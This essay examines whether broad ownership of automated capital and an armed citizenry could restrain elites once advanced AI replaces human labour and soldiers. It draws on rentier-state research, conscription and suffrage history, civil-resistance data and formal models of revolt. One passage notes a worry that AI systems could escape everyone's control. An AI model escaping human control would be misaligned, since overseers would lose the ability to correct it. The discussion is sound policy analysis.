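# Broad Ownership and an Armed Citizenry as Checks on Elites under Advanced AI

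## Why would automation weaken ordinary people's hold over elites?

Broad ownership and an armed citizenry are two arrangements that might let a majority restrain its rulers. Under broad ownership, most people hold a substantial share of productive capital, such as factories, land, data centres and robots, either directly or through a fund. An armed citizenry has enough military capacity, in private hands or in militias, to resist the state or an elite. Both ideas are centuries old, but the prospect of advanced AI has revived interest in them. Advanced AI here means artificial intelligence and robotics able to do most economic and military work without human labour, which nobody has built yet. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar reports that leading AI researchers see a 50% chance that AI will be able to automate all human tasks by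 2047, while several heads of AI companies expect human-level systems within a few years.

The worry is that if machines do the work and the fighting, an elite (the small group that controls the state, the leading AI systems or most productive capital) will no longer need most people. Most people would then lose their leverage, which is the ability to make those in power worse off by refusing to cooperate, leaving, striking or fighting.

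Ordinary people's leverage over elites is de facto power, which rests on what a group can actually do, whatever the law grants it. It differs from the legal power that a constitution grants, such as the vote or access to a court. In a settled democracy the two are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same outcome. A president who loses an election and refuses to go may find that clerks, police officers and generals stop obeying him, so the legal rule holds partly because many people could make it hard to break. Automation could take away their ability to do so while leaving every legal right in place.

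### What rulers have needed from the many

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), one of the fullest statements of the argument, holds that governments, including autocracies, serve human interests as well as they do largely because they cannot run without people. This dependence is a check on governments that nobody designed, and it is less visible than voting.

A state whose wealth comes from its people's work has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, so this dependence covers most of the economy. It also gives workers leverage, because they can halt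 most of a country's production by refusing to work.

Taxes on that labour give people a further hold. Governments depend largely on taxing what their citizens earn, and they can do so cheaply because most people comply without constant coercion. They lose revenue when people stop cooperating or merely grow poorer. Hadshar argues that governments benefit from happier and healthier citizens, who work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel.

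Elites also depend on people to carry out their orders, and even a totalitarian regime has to staff its secret police. Kulveit and colleagues describe two checks within the security apparatus (the police, intelligence services and military). A government cannot do too much harm to the population its forces come from, because those forces can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Civil servants have a milder version of this power because they use their judgment when applying laws.

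The claim is that dependence on their people limits how far and how long rulers can mistreat them, though plenty of regimes have treated their people atrociously while depending on them. The claim combines other people's work in historical sociology, and some parts of it are stronger than others. Scholars still dispute, for instance, how much mass armies did to widen political rights.

### How AI could remove each need

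Earlier machines took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. The argument requires AI to replace workers in nearly all tasks at once, so that they have no other work to move to. Large projects have always needed many workers, and leaders had to persuade them to take part. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million today, as Hadshar points out. A leader who can use AI systems instead of workers has far fewer people to persuade. A strike also does less harm to owners when the strikers add little to output.

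If AI systems generate most output, they also generate most tax revenue, and public spending on human skills no longer pays for itself. Kulveit and colleagues add a complication for every scheme of redistribution. If the state taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but the state gains economic leverage over them because they now depend on it for money instead of funding it.

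Automating the security forces weakens both of their internal checks, because machines don't come from a population whose suffering might turn them against the government, and they replace conscripts who might refuse an order. Better surveillance may also let a government predict unrest and break it up before it can exert any pressure. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Plotters who controlled enough military AI could seize power without persuading other soldiers to stand aside.

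Automating the civil service would similarly weaken ordinary people's hold over elites. AI administrators do not form rival power bases or challenge authority out of conviction, as long as someone keeps them under control. Kulveit and colleagues worry at least as much about AI systems escaping everyone's control, including the elite's, and neither broad ownership nor an armed citizenry is an obvious remedy for that. The proposal here addresses the narrower case in which AI systems obey and the people commanding them are the problem.

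Automation could weaken ordinary people's hold over elites even if no ruler wants it to. Governments that keep human soldiers and officials may fall behind rivals that automate, and companies face the same pressure in their markets. Elections could continue while this happens. *Liberty by Design*, a book-length essay on AI and government, distinguishes implicit checks on power, such as employees and soldiers who may refuse, from explicit ones, and discusses whether the explicit checks would be enough on their own.

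### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already live on income, usually from oil, that depends little on their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases its case about AI on a comparison with these states. It argues that powerful actors look after ordinary people for two reasons: people yield a return, through taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power. Oil weakens the first reason, because better schools do not bring more oil out of the ground, and labour-replacing AI would weaken it much further. As a warning sign, the paper suggests watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in the OECD's mostly rich member states in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30% from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%.

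Outcomes differ greatly among oil states, though. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat from the 1970s on. In Oman child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small entourage kept the oil money.

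Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat, as in most of the Gulf monarchies and especially Oman, bought their people off with welfare. This suggests that people with no economic value to their rulers can still extract a lot from them if they are dangerous, which is the intuition behind an armed citizenry. But Drago and Laine doubt that this would hold under advanced AI, because rulers would still have an incentive to neglect people, a regime that gave way under threat could return to repression, and AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones may end the threat of revolt itself.

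The analogy with oil states also understates the problem, they argue. An oil state still needs some people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and it has a long-term reason to develop other industries because its oil will run out. Neither restraint would apply to a fully automated economy.

### Capital and arms

If people lose the leverage that came with being needed, one answer is to give them another kind. The proposal would spread ownership of automated capital so widely that most people have an income, and a say over production, that don't come from an employer or ministry. It would also spread military capacity so widely that nobody could take the capital away.

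Broad ownership and an armed citizenry are each meant to make up for a weakness in the other. A share in a company is a legal claim that has value only while courts and police enforce it. An elite that commands an automated police force could cancel the shares of a population that had no means to resist. An armed population without ownership would also be vulnerable, because weapons wear out and go out of date. A militia that depends on its opponent's factories, chips and electricity can fight only briefly, and an elite that owned nearly all production could outbuild it.

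On the capital side, the difference between income and control matters a great deal. A person can receive a monthly payment from capital without having any right to decide how it operates. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, argue that the main proposals for sharing the gains from AI differ chiefly in how much control they give citizens over the capital itself. The option with the most control is a "kill switch" that would let each owner shut down some valuable piece of equipment, much as striking workers withhold their labour. The forum post *Automation and political power* also proposes backing owners' legal claims with de facto power, in case a government cuts off their dividends. It argues that something other than legislation must secure ownership, and suggests machines that stop running if enough people withdraw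 their authorisation.

Broad ownership of capital has wide but loose support, from economists to scenario writers. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the proceeds of AI pay for a citizens' dividend. Many of these writers mainly want to prevent poverty, with power a secondary concern.

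An armed citizenry has a different and smaller group of supporters than broad ownership, mostly American gun-rights advocates. Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, a newsletter article, argues that the constitutional right to bear arms reflects a general principle of decentralising dangerous technology, and extends that principle to AI, drones and humanoid robots. Bearing Arms' *Future Weapons Are Already Protected by Second Amendment* (2025) argues that civilians should own future weapons because governments might turn theirs on the public. Both are advocacy, and neither works out how armed civilians would fare against an automated army.

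Hardly anyone connects broad ownership with an armed citizenry. The closest is a single comparison in Trammell and Ho. They suggest that concentrated control of capital might harm everyone in a world of self-replicating drones, and that wide ownership might protect the owners' neighbours too, as the American Founders argued of widespread gun ownership. They offer the analogy in support of spreading capital, as one consideration among several, and do not call for arming anyone.

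### Older versions of the idea

The argument for combining broad ownership with an armed citizenry is much older than the modern arguments for each. James Harrington, an English political theorist writing after the civil war, argued in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) that power follows the balance of property, by which he meant land. If one man owns about three quarters of the land, the result is absolute monarchy. If a nobility does, it is a mixed monarchy, and if the whole people hold the land so that no few can outweigh them, it is a commonwealth. Land also determined who could keep an army, because an army "is a beast that hath a great belly, and must be fed". Harrington proposed a law limiting how much land one person could accumulate, together with a militia of citizens. He counted servants as neither citizens nor soldiers, so his plan still left out many people.

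James Madison took up the military side in *Federalist* No. 46 (1788), written to reassure Americans that the proposed federal government could not enslave them. He estimated that a country can keep at most about one in a hundred of its people in a standing army, which for the United States meant 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers. Against them would stand a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens. Madison also put great weight on the state governments, which would appoint the militia's officers and direct the resistance. His arithmetic assumes that a government must draw its soldiers from the population it means to subdue, so it would not hold for an army of robots.

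In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the economist James Meade imagined highly automated industries that needed few workers, leaving a handful of enormously rich owners and a mass of people reduced to serving them. One remedy he considered was a "property-owning democracy", in which property stays private but nearly everyone has a good deal of it. The political philosopher John Rawls adopted the term from Meade. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he contrasted it with the capitalist welfare state, which tops up low incomes while a small class keeps a near-monopoly of the means of production. Rawls thought that spreading capital from the start would stop that class from controlling the economy and, indirectly, politics. Neither man combined broad ownership with an armed citizenry. Both assumed that the state would go on enforcing citizens' property rights,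 which advanced AI puts in doubt.

### Could people keep their leverage anyway?

The premise that automation would weaken ordinary people's hold over elites may be too pessimistic. Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the most direct recent case for this view in *Liberalism Forever*. They defend liberalism, meaning market economies under democratic government, as the best way to navigate even the far future. They argue that writers who foresee permanent disempowerment underestimate the institutional forces that have kept similar predictions of crisis from coming true in liberal societies. They also ask which of the standard arguments for markets and democracy survive transformative AI. They think most do and several grow stronger, according to Forethought's interview with them, also titled *Liberalism Forever*.

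People have forecast the end of liberal democracy many times, and its survival deserves some weight. But none of the earlier crises removed the state's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so surviving them is weak evidence that democracy would survive one that did. Kulveit and colleagues make the corresponding point about their own side of the argument, that the contribution of human participation is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen its absence. Much then depends on why democracy lasts. Automation leaves the reason in place if democracy lasts because it corrects mistakes and lets powerful people settle their quarrels without bloodshed, but if it lasts because the many can make trouble, the reason disappears when they no longer can.

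Trammell and Ho offer a more concrete reason for doubt. Essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly. Such arrangements can sustain themselves even if the recipients don't work. A rich citizen pays taxes because the others would punish him if he cheated, and they punish him because they would otherwise be punished themselves. This is a good argument against inevitability, but it is less reassuring because today's pensioners vote alongside a working majority that expects to grow old. Trammell and Ho themselves allow that one might want a stronger guarantee than a carefully constructed game among the wealthy.

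The best evidence for the optimists may come from the oil states. Drago and Laine cite work by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Norway, the best-known example, had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it began producing oil, and it kept both. It also still gets most of its public revenue from sources other than oil and still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army.

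## Did arming the many make past societies more democratic?

The idea of an armed citizenry rests on two historical claims, which its supporters often conflate. The first is that states which need large numbers of soldiers have to give those soldiers political rights. The second is that people who own weapons deter rulers from oppressing them. One claim can be true without the other. A conscript who hands back his rifle after his service still has leverage over the government if it will need him in the next war, whereas a farmer who keeps a rifle at home has leverage only if the government fears that he and his neighbours will use their weapons against it.

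The classic statement of the first claim is *Military Organization and Society* (1954), by the sociologist Stanislav Andreski. He argued that a society tends to become less unequal when the state uses a larger share of its population for war, which he called the military participation ratio. His reason, quoted in Liberty and Power's blog post *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), is that the only irreducible form of power is "the ability to compel through the use or the threat of violence". If a few men can do all the fighting, they can also take most of the wealth, whereas rulers who need nearly everyone to fight have to offer them something.

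Andreski's thesis was about equality more than voting. He thought that larger armed forces also push a society towards obedience to a single authority, so a state could need all its men as soldiers and still be a dictatorship. He also considered how easily armed men can suppress everyone else. By 1954 he believed this had become fairly easy, even on a worldwide scale, because transport had improved and organised forces had a growing advantage over unarmed people. He illustrated his theory with examples of societies from ancient China to modern Europe, but such examples hardly test it.

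### Hoplites, rowers, knights and musketeers

Sitaker (2021), in *Is liberal democracy's stability conditioned on historical conditions that no longer obtain?*, combines the standard cases, from Greek infantry to the AK-47, into one argument. The essay argues that when the larger force wins battles, the losers of an election accept the result because the majority would probably beat them in a fight too. A small, well-equipped elite that can defeat a much larger force doesn't have this reason to accept defeat at the polls. The essay is a good guide to the argument, though historians dispute nearly every step.

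Greek cities fought with hoplites, infantrymen who brought their own shields and spears and stood in close ranks. Historians accept that the cities relied on citizens who could afford this equipment, and that many cities gave full political rights only to them. They disagree about how large this group was. An older view holds that the hoplites were a broad class of middling farmers. The historian Hans van Wees argues that many were well-off landowners, which would make the typical hoplite city a wide oligarchy. The Spartans, whose hoplites were the most feared, lived off the labour of the helots, a subject population whom they terrorised.

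The case for the Athenian navy is stronger. A trireme, the standard warship, carried 170 rowers, and most of the citizens among them were too poor to buy armour. In the fifth century BC, an unknown Athenian who disliked democracy conceded that the poor had a fair claim to power because they rowed the ships. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) cites his pamphlet as the earliest known version of the argument that those who fight gain equal rights. But Cleisthenes reformed the Athenian constitution in 508 BC, about 25 years before the city built its great fleet, so the navy may have strengthened a democracy that already existed. Athens also used foreigners and slaves as rowers but seldom made them citizens. One exception was the slaves who rowed at Arginusae in 406 BC, when the city was desperate for men.

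Medieval Europe is supposed to show the reverse. Few people could afford horses, armour and years of training, which in Sitaker's account let a small number of knights dominate a mass of peasants. Few historians would deny the expense, but they have largely abandoned the boldest version of the theory, Lynn White's 1962 claim that the stirrup brought about feudal society. They also stress that much medieval warfare consisted of sieges, in which foot soldiers did much of the work. Flemish townsmen on foot beat French knights at Courtrai in 1302, before handguns mattered. From 1181, English kings required free men to own weapons but did not offer them a vote. Perhaps lords controlled armed force because they already owned the land that paid for it, as Harrington would have said.

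Firearms are the hardest case for the theory. A peasant could learn to use a musket quickly, so if cheap and simple weapons were enough to widen rights, rights should have widened from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth. Instead, absolute monarchs ruled much of continental Europe. The political scientist Brian Downing even argued that the wars of the period destroyed medieval parliaments that might have grown into democracies. The economists Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) reply in *War and Endogenous Democracy* that the armies of the time were professional, and that their theory applies only to mass conscription. That reply is fair, but it implies that the weapon alone did not determine whether rights widened.

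Japan's warlords took up firearms after 1543 and armed large numbers of peasants. But in 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was close to unifying the country, ordered the peasants' weapons confiscated, and the warrior class kept its privileges for nearly three centuries.

### Mass armies and the vote

Mass armies came much later than muskets. Onorato and colleagues collected army sizes and recruitment methods for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and compared 443 country-years of war. After 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, wartime armies were about two million men larger on average. The share of the population in uniform rose by about two percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6%. Onorato and colleagues found no such jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms.

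Their explanation is that before railways an army of millions would have starved, because soldiers can walk to a battlefield but their supplies have to be carried. After 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became practical, the share in uniform fell by about as much as it had risen. This later result is less certain because the great powers have fought few wars since then. If it holds, states needed mass armies for little more than a century, and only because of the technology of the time.

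These findings concern the size of armies, and undemocratic states can also have large armies. The same researchers date universal conscription to 1813 in Prussia, 1873 in Japan, 1874 in Russia and 1953 in Communist China, none of which was a democracy at the time.

Ticchi and Vindigni use a formal model to explain why an elite that needs soldiers might give them the vote and not just money. In the model, the elite conscripts everyone else and wins a war only if enough conscripts fight hard, which demands a sacrifice from each of them. If the elite loses, an enemy permanently takes a fixed share of everyone's income. The elite can offer its soldiers nothing, promise them money later, or promise them the vote.

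The soldiers don't believe the promise of money because the elite will later have both the power and the motive to break it. The model distinguishes two kinds of peace. Just after a war, another breaks out in the next period with a fairly high probability, *q*ᵤ. If none does, the country settles into a safer peace, in which the probability drops to *q*ₚ. The elite is most tempted to stop paying in the safer peace, when it may not need soldiers for years. But it can hand over the vote earlier, while another war still looks likely and it fears that betrayed citizens would refuse to fight. From then on, the citizens set taxes themselves and no longer depend on the promise. If the risk of war were the same in all periods of peace, the vote would add nothing, because any elite that could credibly promise democracy could just as credibly promise the money.

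What an elite concedes to its soldiers depends on how much it would lose in a defeat. If it would lose little, it concedes nothing and accepts the risk of defeat. If it would lose a great deal, it needs the soldiers' goodwill so badly that they can believe even a promise of money, so it can keep political power. It extends the vote only when the potential loss is between these extremes and fighting is burdensome enough that the soldiers demand a lot in return. Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Prussia built an effective mass army with social and economic reforms but few political ones.

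They also point to when countries adopted universal suffrage. Austria did so in 1918 and Germany in 1919, and Britain, which had mobilised 13% of its population, removed most remaining restrictions on men's voting in 1918. But their list also includes Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which adopted it between 1915 and 1919 despite staying neutral in the First World War. Something besides the need to reward soldiers, such as strong labour movements or fear of revolution, led these countries to extend the vote.

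Records of conscription, war and voting rights since 1817 allow a firmer test. Countries that had not yet enfranchised all men extended the vote to poorer men 47 times in 1,371 country-years. The estimated chance of an extension in any year, adjusted for income, urbanisation, rural inequality and reliance on oil or minerals, was about 1.5% without conscription, whether or not the country was at war. With conscription it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. Votes for women, whom these states did not conscript on any scale, did not follow a similar pattern, so a general wartime mood of reform is a less likely explanation. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they rest on only 47 extensions.

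In the same records, conscription had no detectable link with transitions from autocracy to democracy, even after wars. This counts against the more ambitious theory that rulers gave way because they feared their own conscripts. That fear should have been greatest just after a war, when armed men were coming home with no foreign enemy to fight, and it should have produced wider reforms than an extension of the vote. Conscription did not protect democracies from coups either. Argentina had a conscript army in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and its officers overthrew an elected government each time.

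Even where soldiers won rights, some groups got far less for their service than others. The sociologist Yagil Levy calls a group's ability to turn military service into rights and other rewards its "convertibility". More than a million Indians served Britain in the First World War, but India remained under colonial rule after it. Black Americans fought in both world wars while Southern states kept most Black residents from voting. The Soviet Union depended on its people to survive the Second World War, but they gained no say in its government.

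A large military can also endanger democracy. Ticchi and Vindigni suggest that democracy failed to take hold in Latin America partly because the region largely escaped mass warfare. But in a book that draws on two Central American countries, Bowman finds that militarisation harmed democracy. Costa Rica, one of the region's most stable democracies, abolished its army in 1948.

### Other explanations for the rise of democracy

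Armies are only one possible cause of democracy. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research on why democracies arose and why they lasted, then examines how automation would affect each cause. Three explanations for their rise stand out.

One explanation is economic. As countries grew richer, the gap between rich and poor often narrowed, so the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted redistribution. Wealth also became easier to move abroad, which limited how much any government could tax it. Oil fields cannot be moved, which may help explain why rich oil states have stayed authoritarian. Another explanation is the growing need for educated workers, which Kulveit and colleagues also give as a reason governments paid for schools and extended rights. A weakness of this explanation, von Knebel notes, is that schooling takes decades to pay off and no single factory owner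 would gain much from it.

The remaining explanation is security, which von Knebel divides into fear of revolt at home and the need for soldiers against enemies abroad. He finds the need for soldiers more plausible. But his review deliberately focuses on transitions that rulers began or helped along, and leaves out revolutions. That choice makes fear of revolt look less important than it may have been. He also cites work that treats reform in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden as an attempt to prevent unrest.

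Democracies may have lasted for reasons other than broad military participation. Von Knebel cites an estimate that democratisation raises GDP per head by about 20%, and evidence that democracies choose their wars more carefully and win more of them. They also seem to use information better than centralised regimes such as the Soviet Union. He concludes that automated labour and rising inequality threaten democracy most, and that automated armies and cheaper repression contribute. His conclusion rests on other people's research, which often disagrees, but it suggests that restoring military participation alone would replace only one of the conditions that sustained democracy.

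### Do privately held weapons deter rulers?

Von Knebel reports little correlation between democracy and a heavily armed citizenry, though we would expect one if private weapons kept governments democratic. He cites Libya, where civilians held about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 under Muammar Gaddafi. They rose against him in 2011 but needed NATO air power to overthrow him. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated that in 2017 American civilians owned about 120 firearms per 100 people. Yemen, then in a civil war, came next among sovereign states with about 53. Japan had 0.3 and South Korea 0.2, and both were stable democracies.

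Defenders of the theory reasonably answer that armed citizens do not have to win, because a government may hold back just to avoid the expense of putting down a revolt. Such deterrence is hard to see in the data, since the revolts that matter are the ones a government avoided provoking. Gun counts are also a crude measure, because they include hunting rifles whose owners are not organised and do not want to fight anyone. In the comparison with Equatorial Guinea, Oman's rulers do seem to have bought off a population they feared, but they faced an organised rebellion with foreign support, which is different from widespread gun ownership.

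Sitaker's modern examples have a similar limit. The wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan show that large numbers of fighters with AK-47s and similar rifles can outlast far better equipped armies and make a foreign occupation too hard to sustain, but the victors did not found democracies.

Armed citizens don't reliably side with the majority or the law. In Athens, Tennessee, in 1946, returning veterans used guns to force an honest count after the local political machine seized the ballot boxes. In Wilmington, North Carolina, in 1898, armed white supremacists overthrew an elected city government in which Black citizens held office. Gun-rights advocates often cite the Tennessee veterans, but Wilmington is at least as relevant to how private weapons affect democracy.

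The evidence that mass armies made societies more democratic is much stronger than the evidence that private weapons did, though it supports a narrower claim than many proponents think. States that depended on conscripts in wartime were more likely to extend the vote to more men, apparently as part of a bargain. Little evidence suggests that gun ownership has had a similar effect. This is discouraging for the idea of an armed citizenry under advanced AI, because the better-supported mechanism depends on the state needing soldiers, and private gun ownership does not restore that need.

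### Campaigns without weapons

People have also brought down governments without arms. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about 26% of the violent ones. Five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, a country had a 57% chance of being a democracy, compared with less than 6% after a successful violent one.

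They explain the difference mostly by size and defection. Nonviolent campaigns had about 200,000 members on average, some four times as many as violent ones, because joining a march or a strike takes no weapon or training and less willingness to risk death. A movement that large includes relatives and neighbours of the regime's soldiers, police officers and civil servants. Some of those serving the regime refuse orders to shoot, and others change sides once they suspect that it is finished. An armed attack tends to have the opposite effect, because it gives soldiers a reason to stick together and shoot back. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the troops he sent to parliament were visibly reluctant to use force, and lawmakers got in and voted the decree down within hours. Automating the security forces would take away this power to refuse.

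Critics dispute how Chenoweth and Stephan classified their cases. Many campaigns they classed as nonviolent included some violence. In South Africa, for example, the African National Congress had an armed wing. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that rioting and stone-throwing were common in supposedly peaceful democratic uprisings and were associated with political liberalisation. Fabrice Lehoucq, who studied Central America, argued that the dataset missed failed peaceful movements, which are less well documented than wars. Selection is also a problem, because people often take up arms after peaceful protest has failed or where it looks hopeless. Violent campaigns may therefore face harder opponents from the start. Chenoweth and Stephan still found an advantage for nonviolence after controlling for regime type, but such controls can't account for everything rebels know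 about their government.

These objections cast doubt on the 53% figure as a success rate for purely nonviolent campaigns. They give much less support to the case for private guns, because the violence that Kadivar and Ketchley associate with liberalisation involved stones and petrol bombs, not rifles.

Both kinds of campaign have since become less successful. In a 2020 update, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of armed ones had succeeded since 2010. To explain the decline in nonviolent success, Chenoweth pointed to smaller crowds, a reliance on street protest over strikes, and governments that had learned how to divide and outlast a movement. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010.

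## What happens to the threat of revolt when machines replace workers?

The threat of revolt can change what rulers do even if no one revolts, because they may make concessions to prevent it. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this idea to explain why nineteenth-century European elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. The puzzle is why these elites didn't just hand out money and keep their power.

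Their answer is that the elite has a commitment problem, like the one it has with its conscripts in Ticchi and Vindigni's model. An elite that redistributes money during a crisis can stop once the crisis has passed, and the poor know this. The vote is harder to take back, so granting it can make a promise of future redistribution believable.

### A passing threat and a lasting one

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. Most of the time the poor are too disorganised to revolt, but with probability *q* in each period they get a chance to overthrow the government and take over the country's capital, though the fighting destroys part of it. The rich see the danger coming and can either tax themselves to pay the poor for as long as it lasts, or extend the vote, after which the majority sets taxes permanently.

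If the poor rarely get a chance to revolt, the rich cannot prevent a revolt with payments alone. The poor expect the money to stop once they lose the ability to revolt, so they would rather revolt while they can, and the rich have to offer the vote. If the chances are frequent, the rich will have to keep paying anyway, which makes their promise credible and lets them hold on to power. A lasting threat is therefore less likely to produce democracy than a passing one. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century but no real democracy until 1919, while Britain and France widened the vote with much weaker labour movements.

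By the same reasoning, an armed citizenry that poses a permanent threat, as its supporters want, could extract steady payments from an elite without ever gaining a formal share of power.

British history suggests that the threat of revolt can lead elites to make concessions, but not necessarily to the workers whom machines replace. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The years before had seen the Luddite riots, the Peterloo Massacre and the Swing Riots of 1830, in which farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were replacing them. The government made concessions to the middle classes in the Reform Act of 1832, which raised the electorate to 813,000 but left about 23 million people, including the labourers, without the vote. It used force against the displaced workers, and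 the courts transported hundreds of the Swing rioters to Australia. Working men in the towns did not get the vote until 1867, the year after riots in Hyde Park.

Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class probably contributed to the extension of the vote, alongside fear of revolt. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, argue that much of the British elite stood to gain from reform, because a larger electorate led politicians to hand out fewer favours and provide more public works such as sanitation. The vote's effect on redistribution is also uncertain. Aidt, in *Democratization and the Size of Government*, finds that public spending per head in Western Europe tended to be higher where more people could vote, but that the pattern for tax revenue was mixed and perhaps not causal. Acemoglu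 and Robinson (2018) posted a correction to their original paper, but more recent models, including Acemoglu's work on automation, still build on its central argument.

### Revolutions abroad as a test

The threat of revolution is as hard to measure as the deterrent effect of private guns. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) measures it indirectly, using revolutions in other countries. News of an uprising abroad can encourage a government's opponents and alarm its supporters, even if nothing at home has changed. The paper records 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and uses the 16 major ones for its main estimates. Some estimates give more weight to events in countries that were nearby or had a related language.

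Each additional revolution in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform there. For a country with a 4% chance of reform in an ordinary year, that would mean a chance of about 7%. The link appears to hold outside Europe too. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a summary of the research for general readers, mentions similar findings for sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007.

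These findings are correlations, but fairly robust ones. Aidt and Jensen control for factors including income, urbanisation, education, war and inequality, and calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. A harder problem is that revolutions spread ideas as well as fear, so a king who gave way after hearing the news from Paris may have been partly persuaded by those ideas. But Frederik VII of Denmark made his concessions in March 1848 with a restless crowd outside the palace, which suggests fear more than persuasion. The Russian Revolution may also help explain why neutral Sweden widened its suffrage after the First World War.

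Aidt and Jensen's model also includes repression, the use of surveillance and force to prevent or defeat revolt. An elite that faces a serious threat compares the cost of repression with everything it would lose under democracy from then on. It extends the vote if repression would cost more, and otherwise responds to the same news from abroad with a crackdown. The historical bargain between rulers and the poor therefore depended on force being expensive, and automation could make it cheaper.

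### How automation affects the odds of revolt

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, combine a model of automation with a model of revolution, which they believe is new. In their economy, production consists of many tasks, and a unit of capital can do any of them as productively as a worker. With *K* units of capital and *L* workers, competing firms automate a share *K*/(*K* + *L*) of the tasks. With five machines and ten workers, machines do a third of the tasks and workers receive two thirds of all income. With ninety machines and the same ten workers, machines do nine tenths of the tasks and workers receive a tenth of the income.

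In this example, each worker earns as much as before, but the owners' income grows with their stock of machines. The danger of revolt comes from the gap between workers' and owners' incomes.

A worker who stays at home keeps the wage, *w*. One who joins a revolt gives up the wage, bears a further cost, *c*, and receives a benefit, *b*, if the revolt succeeds. The benefit is the satisfaction of taking part in a successful movement, and the model makes it proportional to capital income per worker:

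*b* = *βrK*/*L*

Here *r* is the return on a unit of capital, and *β* measures how strongly the owners' wealth tempts workers to revolt.

A revolt succeeds only if enough people join, and nobody knows exactly how many that is. Each worker has slightly different information about the strength of the regime and joins if it looks weak enough. Economists call this kind of coordination problem a global game. A worker who is just undecided has no idea whether few or many others will join, and treats every level of turnout as equally likely. That worker joins if the benefit, multiplied by the chance of success, covers what he or she would give up, *w* + *c*. Suppose that *w* + *c* is a quarter of *b*. The undecided worker then needs a 25% chance of success, and the revolt defeats any regime that three quarters of the potential rebels could bring down. If all strengths of regime are equally likely,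 the regime survives with a probability of 25%. In general, the probability is

(*w* + *c*)/*b*

The paper drops *c* from this point on, so the probability of survival is total wages divided by the product of *β* and total capital income. If *β* is 3.25, the regime has a 31% chance of surviving a given period when there are as many machines as workers, and a 15% chance when there are twice as many. No single firm has a reason to limit its use of machines, because its own machines make almost no difference to the risk.

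This picture leaves out some things that affect coordination. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026), an independent researcher, argues that personalised media make revolt harder to organise because people no longer know what everyone else has seen. Ova also calculates that after a fall in living standards, people are willing to revolt for only about four to nine years before they get used to it. These results are also theoretical, but they suggest that discontent over automation would not automatically lead to an uprising.

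### Limiting automation, sharing the gains or using force

In a letter for the 2025 Davos summit, 100 millionaires openly described the choice as "taxes or pitchforks". Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a state that acts only for the owners of capital. It can share the gains, but it can also limit automation or repress workers.

If limiting automation is the state's only tool, the state does best for the owners by choosing the level of automation that maximises total wages. The owners' expected income is their capital income multiplied by the regime's chance of survival, and higher capital income lowers that chance in exact proportion, so the two effects cancel. A few rulers have reportedly limited automation to protect workers. The Roman emperor Vespasian rewarded an engineer who had found a cheap way to move heavy columns, but refused to use the invention because the poor needed the work.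 Elizabeth I turned down William Lee's knitting machine for a similar reason.

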